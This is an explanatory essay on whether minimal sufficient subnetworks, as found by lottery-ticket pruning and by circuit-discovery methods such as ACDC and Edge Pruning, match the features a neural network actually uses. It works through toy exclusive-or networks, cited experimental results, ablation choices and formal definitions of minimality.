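# Whether a minimal sufficient subnetwork is the same thing as the features a network uses

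## Subnetworks, features and what it would take for them to be the same

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers can delete many of these numbers from a trained network, sometimes most of them, and still get nearly the same outputs on a chosen task. The remaining part is called a subnetwork.

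According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), a key assumption of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they compute, is that a sparse subset of the network executes the algorithm behind a behaviour. The paper cites results on deleting weights as support for this assumption. A further inference is that if this subnetwork is enough to produce the behaviour, its parts must be the features the full network relied on, where features are roughly the properties of the input that the network represents internally. This inference combines several claims, which can be distinguished using a very small network.

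### A network with six weights

Kang, in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a set of lecture notes, teaches with a network of two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its task is "exclusive or": the answer should be yes when exactly one of the two inputs is on, and no otherwise. A unit is a place in the network that holds one number, and that number is the unit's activation for the input at hand. A weight is a learned number that scales the signal passing from one unit to another. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a fixed offset, then replaces any negative result with zero. The following weights solve the task, with x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the hidden units and y for the output:

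h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has six weights. The four between the inputs and the hidden units have size 1, and the two from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −2. Any output above one half counts as a yes.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each of the six weights. Pruning multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, so a zero removes the weight. On the full task, removing any one of the six weights makes at least one answer wrong. But suppose the chosen behaviour covers only cases where x₁ and x₂ are not both on. Then h₂ is always zero, so the three weights that touch it can be removed. The remaining three give y = x₁ + x₂, which is correct in all of these cases. This subnetwork is sufficient for the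 behaviour without retraining, and it is minimal in the sense that no further weight can be removed.

Both "sufficient" and "minimal" need qualification. Lottery-ticket research looks for "winning tickets", subnetworks that have to match the full network only after retraining. Interpretability researchers look for "circuits", which have to reproduce one behaviour without retraining. "Minimal" has more than one meaning in each line of work.

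### Features as directions

For each input, the two hidden activations give a point in a plane, either (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1). This plane is the layer's activation space, and a layer with a thousand units has a thousand-dimensional activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space, where a direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer.

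The small network shows why directions matter. Neither hidden unit alone represents "exactly one input is on", since h₁ is higher when both inputs are on than when one is, and h₂ is zero whether one input is on or none. The combination h₁ − 2h₂, which corresponds to the direction (1, −2), does represent it, because it equals 0 when no inputs are on, 1 when one is, and 0 when both are. Someone who examined the hidden units one at a time would not find the property the network was trained to detect.

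Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit. It uses the third without insisting on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still describes satisfying formal definitions as elusive. The most useful definition for asking what pruning does comes from a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. These two conditions need separate tests.

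### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers usually test prediction with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from a network's activations. In the small network, the combination 2h₁ + h₂ equals 0, 2 or 5 when none, one or both of the inputs are on, so a probe could recover the exact count and therefore separate "none" from "both" without error.

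The hidden activations differ between none and both, but the output does not depend on that difference. Adding any multiple of (2, 1) to the hidden activations leaves y unchanged, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

A probe could not have shown this, because it takes an intervention, which means changing the activations and watching the output. For example, amnesic probing erases the direction that a probe has found, and activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, distinguish the information that is present from the information that is used, and argue that an analysis must examine both. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, had already reviewed attempts to add interventions to probing, because a successful probe does not always find something the network uses. *Decodability is Not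 Causality* (2026) uses the terms "readouts" and "drivers" for this distinction.

Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output after an intervention does not prove that the erased information was unused, since a redundant copy elsewhere may have supported the behaviour. This also applies to pruning, which is an intervention on weights. If a subnetwork is sufficient, it can produce the behaviour without the deleted weights, but those weights may still have contributed to the behaviour in the full network.

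### More features than dimensions

A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but a network may have three properties to represent in it. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces the features to share units and weights.

Suppose three features each produce a pattern of activation along one of three equally spaced directions in the plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature by multiplying the current activations by its direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only the first feature is on, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, and setting them to zero leaves the correct readings. If the first two features are on together, each reads 0.5 where it should read 1. If all three are on, the activations cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works well only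 when features are rarely on at the same time. Elhage and colleagues explain that it could be useful in large networks because a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

The same arrangement is hard to interpret unit by unit, since the first unit responds to all three features. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are common in real networks. However, Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models and that polysemantic units can arise without it.

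Pruning a single weight here can make two features hard to tell apart without removing either. If the mask deletes the weight 0.87 that belongs to the second feature, that feature produces the pattern (−0.5, 0), which registers 0.25 along the original directions of both the second and third features.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering the three directions from the two-dimensional activations. It is a separate, auxiliary network, which researchers train on the activations of the one they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

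‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z scaled by a constant λ, penalises using too many entries at once. Each column of D is then a direction and a candidate feature. On the three-spoked wheel, the ideal result would be a dictionary with three columns, one per spoke.

The autoencoder's entries are only candidate features. Sharkey and colleagues prefer to call them "latents", partly because "feature" already has too many meanings, and they note that the latents depend heavily on the data used to train the autoencoder. A latent that fires on a recognisable property meets the predictive half of the definition, but an intervention is still needed to show that it meets the causal half.

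### Three things called sparse

Sparse autoencoders, sparse networks and sparse circuits all have "sparse" in the name, which makes it easy to slide from one to another. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short online note, sets out the distinction:

- Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are zero.
- Activation sparsity means that each feature is on only occasionally.
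- Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features.

Pruning guarantees only that a network's weights are sparse. The three-spoked wheel works best with very sparse activations, yet five of its six weights are nonzero. Conversely, a heavily pruned network may have few weights left, each serving many features, so the connections between features remain dense.

The note does say that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity, provided one takes the network's own units and channels to be its features. For a network trained in the ordinary way and then pruned, that assumption is most of what is in dispute. It is more plausible for the models in Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Training forces most of their weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so the network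 has to form its features under that constraint. Even then, Gao and colleagues treat a circuit's size as only a proxy for how well a person can understand it.

### Four questions

A subnetwork cannot literally be the same thing as a set of features, because a mask selects weights and a feature is a direction in activations. Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish "where" a computation happens from "what" it computes, and they count an explanation as complete only when it supplies both. The two could still correspond closely enough for one to serve as a guide to the other. Whether they do depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

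In the three-weight example, the full network's features do not survive in the subnetwork. Without h₂, the direction that represented whether exactly one input is on instead represents how many are on. The two are equivalent on the inputs that defined the behaviour, so the sufficiency test could not have detected the change.

When a minimal subnetwork does keep some weights, they may not play the same role as in the full network. If the second input is always on, the six-weight network answers yes when the first input is off and no when it is on. It gives the same answers without the weight from x₁ to h₁, though its outputs are then 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and removing any other weight as well would make some answers wrong. In the full network, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, but in the subnetwork it is always 1. The mask keeps the weight from h₁ to the output unchanged, but that weight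 now carries a constant instead of a count. Researchers call a circuit faithful when it works the way the full network does, so this subnetwork gives the right answers but is not faithful.

A network can contain more than one minimal sufficient subnetwork. Suppose we add to the original network a third hidden unit, h₃, that is an exact copy of h₁, and let the output be h₁ + h₃ − 4h₂. The network still gets all four inputs right, and continues to if we remove either h₁ or h₃ along with its weights. This leaves two different subnetworks, each with six of the nine weights. Each is sufficient, and minimal in the sense that it needs all six. A researcher who found one would report that h₁ represents the count, and a researcher who found the other would report that h₃ does, but in the full network both do.

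Kept parts do not always match features one to one. One feature can need many parts, as "exactly one input is on" needs all six weights of the original network. One part can also serve many features, as every unit in the three-spoked wheel does. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

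Answering yes to one question does not settle the others. In the network with the copied unit, for example, each subnetwork preserves the count and keeps its counting unit in its original role, but neither is unique.

One reason to look inside a network is the hope of confirming that something is absent. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but not that it is missing. A pruned network is also poor evidence that something is absent, unless the features survive pruning. Someone who studied only the three-weight network would find a plain adder and predict a yes when both inputs are on. The full network outputs no, and the mask removed the part responsible for that output.

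## How lottery-ticket pruning works and what its mask stores

By 2018, engineers could remove more than 90% of the weights of some trained networks without losing accuracy. Training the small network from the start would have taken less computation, but the small networks left by pruning usually learned poorly when trained from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that these small networks could learn as well as the full network if they began from the right weights. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its random starting weights were lucky.

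### Train, prune, rewind, repeat

Their method was iterative magnitude pruning, which *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes as the primary way to find tickets. It has five steps:

1. Give every weight a random starting value, and save a copy of these values.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, typically 20% of those that are left, by setting their entries in the mask to zero.
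4. Rewind each remaining weight to its saved value.
5. Train again with the mask fixed, and return to step 3 until the network is as small as desired or its accuracy drops.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave a fraction 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% after three rounds, about 11% after ten and 3.5% after fifteen. A network with 266,000 weights would have about 28,600 left after ten rounds. This would take eleven full training runs, including one to test the final ticket.

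Pruning uses the trained weight values only to choose the mask. Rewinding then discards them, so the mask is the only result of training that carries over to the next round.

A weight's size is a rough guide to whether the network needs it. In the six-weight "exclusive or" network, the procedure would first remove one of the five weights of size 1, which would make at least one answer wrong. Retraining the remaining weights may correct such errors.

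### The hypothesis and its controls

Frankle and Carbin hypothesize that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, "when trained in isolation", can match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, so that m ⊙ θ₀ is the subnetwork before training. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on held-out data) at step j, with test accuracy a. Under the hypothesis, there is an m that keeps far fewer weights and for which the subnetwork reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

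They tested this on six image classifiers. Lenet classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other five sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

| Network | Weights | Smallest share that still matched the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | about 2% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | about 2% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | about 2% |
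| Resnet-18 | 274,000 | 11.8%, with warmup |
| VGG-19 | 20 million | 1.5%, with warmup |

Moderate pruning improved Lenet's performance. With 21% of its weights, Lenet reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and with 13.5% its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher. At the usual step size, the two deepest networks yielded no tickets without warmup, which gradually raises the size of the training steps from zero.

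In the main control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. For Lenet, these reinitialised networks began to fall below the full network's accuracy when 21% of the weights were left, while the original tickets did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as its reinitialised copies and was half a percentage point more accurate. Frankle and Carbin also found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the explanation that they had started close to their final values.

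The control was less decisive at moderate sparsity. Conv-2 and Conv-4 at first kept or improved their accuracy when pruned and given new random weights. VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random weights, as another group had reported and Frankle and Carbin confirmed. The original starting weights mattered only once the network was much smaller.

These tickets are minimal in a weak sense. Each is the smallest matching network in one sequence of nested masks, and the experiments did not rule out a smaller one elsewhere in the same network. Ticket size also depends on the procedure, since pruning to the target in a single round produced larger tickets than pruning gradually.

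### Rewinding to an early step

The original recipe failed on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried it on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. The subnetworks finished 2.4 percentage points below the full networks, about as accurate as the same masks with fresh random weights. Standard versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fell short by 3.2 and 2.8 points. (The "Resnet-18" of 2018 was in fact a ResNet-20, as the later paper notes.)

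They fixed this by saving the weights after training the full network for k steps, then rewinding to those values instead of the random initial ones. Subnetworks of ResNet-20 began to match the full network's accuracy when k was around 500, less than 1% of the way through training, and those of ResNet-50 after about 5% of training.

To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a subnetwork on the same data in different random orders, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. They measured the error of the blended networks αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for values of α between 0 and 1. If the error rises along this line, there is a barrier between the two solutions. If it stays flat, the solutions are linearly connected and the subnetwork is stable, meaning that the order of the data does not change which region of solutions it reaches. At the extreme sparsities they studied, subnetworks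 matched the full network only when they were stable. Small networks were stable from the start, and larger ones became stable early in training.

A subnetwork rewound to weights from early in training does not start from its original random values, so Frankle and colleagues call it "matching" instead of "winning". Many later papers use "winning ticket" for both.

### What the mask carries from round to round

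Lottery-ticket pruning chooses the mask at the end of training but applies it to weights from near the beginning. This mask works better than a random one or one that removes the smallest weights at the rewinding point, and the reason isn't obvious. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked in the loss landscape for the information the mask carries from the end of training.

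A network with D weights is a point in D-dimensional space, and we can picture its error as the height of the ground at that point. A mask that keeps d weights confines training to a d-dimensional slice, where all the other coordinates are zero. A region of points with about the same error or less surrounds each trained solution, and a straight line from the solution to any of these points crosses no barrier of higher error.

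Paul and colleagues found that, at higher sparsities, a round of pruning succeeded when the new slice passed through the region around the previous solution, and retraining then ended inside that region. When a round failed, the retrained network lay outside the region, which suggests that the slice had missed it. For ResNet-20, successive solutions were both matching and connected when the weights went back to step 2,000, but neither when they went back to step 0 or step 250. The mask therefore identifies a smaller set of coordinates that contains a good solution near the previous one.

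Retraining can find that solution because training from a late enough rewinding point is robust. Paul and colleagues shifted the rewound weights in a random direction, as far as pruning would have moved them, and training still led to the same connected region.

The geometry also explains why pruning has to be gradual. Suppose D weights are left, pruning moves the network a distance R, and rᵢ is how far the network can move in the i-th direction before its error becomes too high. For a random slice and a bowl-shaped landscape, the number of weights that must remain for the slice to hit the region is roughly

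d* = D − Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

With 100 weights and every rᵢ equal to R, each term of the sum is one half, so d* is 50 and about half the weights can be pruned. If pruning moves the network three times as far, R triples, each term is one tenth, d* is 90, and only about ten weights can be pruned. Pruning many weights at once makes R large because some of those weights are large. The landscape also gets steeper as the network shrinks, so the fraction of weights that can be pruned falls each round.

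This formula predicted the limits of random pruning well. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted, because small weights tend to lie along flat directions, where changes have little effect on the loss. Retraining also produces new small weights to prune in the next round. Fine-tuning, which continues training at a low learning rate, does not, and Paul and colleagues attribute its failure to reach the same sparsity to this.

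A mask chosen in this way is partly a record of the training data. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) propose counting a sparse network's effective parameters as the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data (the number of bits one gives about the other). A mask that keeps 50,000 of a million weights could hold up to about 286,000 bits, because there are so many ways to choose those weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that masks from iterative pruning hold a lot of information about the data, while masks chosen before training hold little. That would explain why tickets exist but are hard to find without first training the dense network. Their theorem concerns networks that fit noisy data smoothly, and the amount of information in real masks is still largely an assumption.

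### Masks, signs and starting values

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the mask's positions are less informative on their own than the early papers implied. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, took masks from three methods that prune during training and used them to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 10% of its weights. The results for one of these methods, AC/DC, were typical:

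| What the network started with | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original sparse network, for comparison | 74.7% |
| Learned mask, learned signs | 74.9% |
| Learned mask, learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% |
| Learned mask, random weights | 70.6% |

With random weights, the learned masks did no better than random masks. Adding the learned signs to the mask recovered all of the lost accuracy, while adding the learned sizes recovered almost none of it. A weight's sign determines whether it raises or lowers the next unit's input. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) had already identified signs as the part of the starting weights that matters. It also found masks that work on random weights without any training.

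Signs may also explain why large networks need late rewinding. In Gadhikar and colleagues' experiments, about half the signs changed during training, mostly in the first ten passes through the data, so resetting the weights to their random starting values would undo those changes. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) similarly found that most weights in the final mask already had their final signs by the end of warmup.

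However, a mask and signs are not always enough. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) obtained theirs by learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights between pruning rounds and restarts only the schedule of step sizes. With that mask, those signs and new random weight magnitudes, a network trained poorly unless it also inherited the trained parameters of its normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Oh and colleagues changed the pruning procedure to reduce this dependence. With the new masks and signs, randomly initialised ResNet-50s reached 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet with 27% of the weights, against 75.26% for the dense network. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, though the signs come from a trained network, and Oh and colleagues still call finding a winning ticket an open problem.

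A mask also depends on the order of a network's hidden units, which is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a mask made for the old order may now keep the wrong weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a second dense network from a different initialization, matched its units to the first network's by their activations, and reordered the mask to fit. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity, training from the new initialization gave 89.4% accuracy with the reordered mask and 88.7% with the unchanged mask. The original ticket reached 91.2%.

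Networks trained with the reordered mask disagreed with one another on about 11% of test images, compared with 3.5% for repeated runs of the original ticket. Most of the ticket's consistency therefore came from combining the mask with its starting weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a small model, where the ticket is a mask plus its initial values.

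### Sufficient as it stands, or only after retraining

Let θ be the weights of the trained dense network. A subnetwork is sufficient without further training if m ⊙ θ still produces the chosen behaviour. It is a winning ticket if training m ⊙ θ₀, or the same mask applied to weights from early in training, produces a network about as accurate as the dense one. This new network has different weights from θ because it learned them in a separate training run. It may also give different answers even if its accuracy is equal, since two networks that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on up to 20% of them.

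A ticket therefore shows that a small network can learn the task from a certain starting point. It is not direct evidence of how the trained dense network does the task, because the dense network may rely on weights that the ticket has learned to work without.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training a dense network amounts to finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork. If that were true, the ticket might also be the part of the dense network that performs the task. They said they had not tested the conjecture, and a ticket's success when trained alone does not test it.

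*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence that retraining a ticket leads back to a solution already found. The researchers pruned a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet until 20% of its weights were left. They then applied the resulting mask to early weights from the same run and to random weights, and trained both. The retrained tickets ended up more than five times closer to the pruned network in weight space than the networks that started from random weights, and the straight line between the tickets and the pruned network had no loss barrier. The tickets disagreed with the pruned network on 9.4% of test images, against 20.3% for the random-weight networks. Two networks pruned from different random starts disagreed on about 16%.

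So retraining a ticket is far from solving the problem afresh. But Evci and colleagues compared the retrained ticket with a network that had itself adapted to pruning, and with a disagreement of 9.4%, the two may still work differently.

The evidence has changed on whether the connection extends to the dense network. Paul and colleagues found that successive tickets were linearly connected, but that the dense network and the sparsest ticket might not be. Adnan and colleagues attribute the barrier between those two to variance collapse, in which averaging the weights of two networks produces a network whose activations vary too little. After they rescaled the activations to correct for this, the barrier between the dense solution and the ticket stayed small up to 90% sparsity.

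Even a perfectly flat line would not show that two networks compute in the same way. The "exclusive or" network and its three-weight subnetwork represent different things but give the same answers unless both inputs are on. Gradually shrinking the three weights that touch h₂ to zero changes none of those answers, so there is no barrier between the two networks.

Pruning without retraining allows a more direct comparison, because the remaining weights keep their trained values. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the top singular vectors of each layer's weights, which are the directions the layer amplifies most. In a VGG image classifier, magnitude pruning preserved many more of these vectors than random pruning at the same sparsity, although agreement with the unpruned network broke down in the deeper layers. These directions are properties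 of the trained network, but they are not necessarily features.

In the early rounds of Paul and colleagues' experiments, the network stayed in the low-error region after pruning, so it was sufficient without retraining. In later rounds, pruning moved it out of that region, and only retraining brought it back. The smallest tickets, which look most like a compact description of the task, come from these later rounds.

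## How circuits are found by masking a trained network

In circuit discovery, researchers prune a trained network without retraining it, looking for a small part that still produces a particular behaviour.

Researchers usually replace the activations of the parts outside the circuit with other values, rather than deleting those parts, and then run the whole network. A circuit is sufficient only together with these replacement values, and the choice of values affects which parts appear to be needed.

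### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of components. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs process each token separately. For each token there is a running total called the residual stream. Each component reads the total, computes an output and adds that output to the total. If y₀ is the encoded prompt and yⱼ is the output of component j, then component i computes

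yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

Because the input is a sum, researchers can change one term without changing the others. They treat the components as nodes of a graph and the terms as edges, so the edge from j to i is the contribution of yⱼ to the input of component i. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million weights, has about 32,000 of these edges. Each edge carries a whole vector of activations, so removing one is a much coarser change than removing a weight.

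Researchers define a behaviour by a set of prompts and a way of scoring the output. One standard example uses prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. Researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that changes the crucial detail, for example by replacing 1517 with 1501.

### Removing one edge at a time

The first widely used automatic method was ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

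1. Take a node and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the output moves from that of the full network.
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for the remaining nodes.

If G is the full network and H is what remains of it, ACDC removes an edge e when

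D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had identified. But results varied with the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case with the order in which ACDC tested the edges. ACDC also tended to miss components that make the correct answer less likely. The network uses these components, but a search for whatever supports the behaviour is likely to remove them.

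### Learning the mask

Testing edges one by one is slow, and an edge's importance can depend on which others are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjust the whole mask at once by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. The weights stay frozen. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, which blends its activation y on the original prompt with its activation ỹ on the corrupted one:

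z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ

At z = 1 the edge works normally, and at z = 0 it carries only the corrupted value. The aim is to find the circuit C that minimises

average of D(output of G on x ‖ output of C on x and x̃)

subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

where x and x̃ are the original and corrupted prompts, |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges, and c is the share of edges to remove. In practice, a penalty for keeping too many edges enforces the constraint. The method draws each z from a distribution that favours values of exactly 0 and 1, and any values left in between are rounded at the end.

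Bhaskar and colleagues compared this with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge in one step. The task was indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
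|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69.

Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model over a hundred times larger. On a task of evaluating logical expressions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. Although the accuracies were similar, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the examples. Bhaskar and colleagues add that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

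Other methods mask nodes instead of edges. Gao and colleagues did this for their weight-sparse language models, and Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, adapted their approach to image classifiers. Each of the 74,160 nodes in Zhang's network has a learned score mᵢ, and the circuit keeps the nodes with positive scores. The scores minimise

average prediction loss + λ Σ σ(mᵢ)

Here σ maps each score to between 0 and 1, so the sum is a smooth count of the nodes kept, and λ sets the penalty for each node kept. Circuits for a single image class contained 15% of the nodes on average.

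The prediction loss can compare the circuit's answers with the correct ones or with the full network's. Gao and colleagues use the correct answers. Zhang uses the network's own decisions, because training on correct answers rewards a circuit for fixing the network's mistakes. A circuit that fixes them may follow rules the network does not use.

The size of a learned circuit also depends on how closely it has to match the network. The same λ gives different levels of agreement in different networks, so Zhang trims circuits to the same level of agreement before comparing their sizes.

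### What replaces a removed part

Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input. ACDC and Edge Pruning normally use resampling, with the corrupted prompt as the other input.

The "exclusive or" network from the first section shows how much the choice can matter. It computes y = h₁ − 2h₂ and answers yes when y is above one half. Suppose we keep h₁, ablate h₂, and test the four possible inputs equally often:

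| Ablation | Value given to h₂ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 75% |
| Mean | 0.25 | 25% |
| Resampling | 0 three times in four, otherwise 1 | 69% on average |

With mean ablation, the output is 0.5 when one input is on, just too low to count as a yes, and 1.5 when both are on, which wrongly counts as a yes. Mean ablation also sets h₂ to 0.25, a value it never has in normal use. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because replacing activations with zeros or averages can put a network in a state that no real input would produce.

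Resampling has its own bias. If a component's activation is the same on the original and corrupted prompts, ablating it doesn't change the output, even if the behaviour depends on it. For example, a prompt with 1517 and a prompt with 1501 both need a number at the end of the sentence, so the circuit could omit a component that only signals that a number comes next. The circuit would then contain what makes the answer differ between the two prompts, but not everything needed to produce the answer.

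Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. ACDC did poorly with resampling but recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports that zero ablation usually produced much smaller circuits than mean ablation in weight-sparse language models. The experiments used zero ablation for this reason, but the post concludes that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits. For the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name, the mean-ablation circuits would have had about 100 nodes instead of about ten.

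The choice of ablation method can also change a comparison between networks. Zhang found that a network with 90% of its weights removed had slightly larger circuits than the original under mean ablation, but found no clear difference under resampling.

### How LayerNorm amplifies what is left

Transformers use LayerNorm to rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps their size roughly constant. Ablation usually shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

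Suppose ten components each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct answer, and s is 20. After LayerNorm divides by s, their combined contribution is 10/20 = 0.5. If a mask keeps only one of the ten and s falls to 2, the contribution is still 1/2 = 0.5. The output is unchanged, so the other nine components appear unnecessary even though they supported the answer.

One remedy is to freeze the scale by dividing by the value of s from the full network on the same input. The remaining component would then contribute only 1/20 = 0.05. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that freezing made circuits much larger at the same level of performance. Freezing did not reliably make them more faithful, since the circuits generalised better to new prompts in one model and worse in another.

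Zhang clamps the LayerNorm scale by dividing by the larger of the full network's scale and the masked network's own. This prevents amplification but still lets LayerNorm shrink activations that ablation has made larger. Without the clamp, agreement with the full network fell much more for some models than for others, which made the circuits of pruned models look smaller than they should.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

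Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output combines all six nodes with ⊕ (exclusive or), so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels with v₃ and v₄ with v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit is sufficient here if it also outputs x₂ on every input.

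| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} |

Quasi-minimality is weak enough that the whole six-node network satisfies it, because removing v₁ breaks the network. Local minimality is stronger, but {v₁, v₂, v₃} satisfies it even though v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, because removing either one alone breaks the circuit.

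A search that removes nodes one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can get stuck for this reason. In the toy network, it removes v₆ and then stops with five nodes. Removing any one of those alone gives wrong answers, so more passes would not help.

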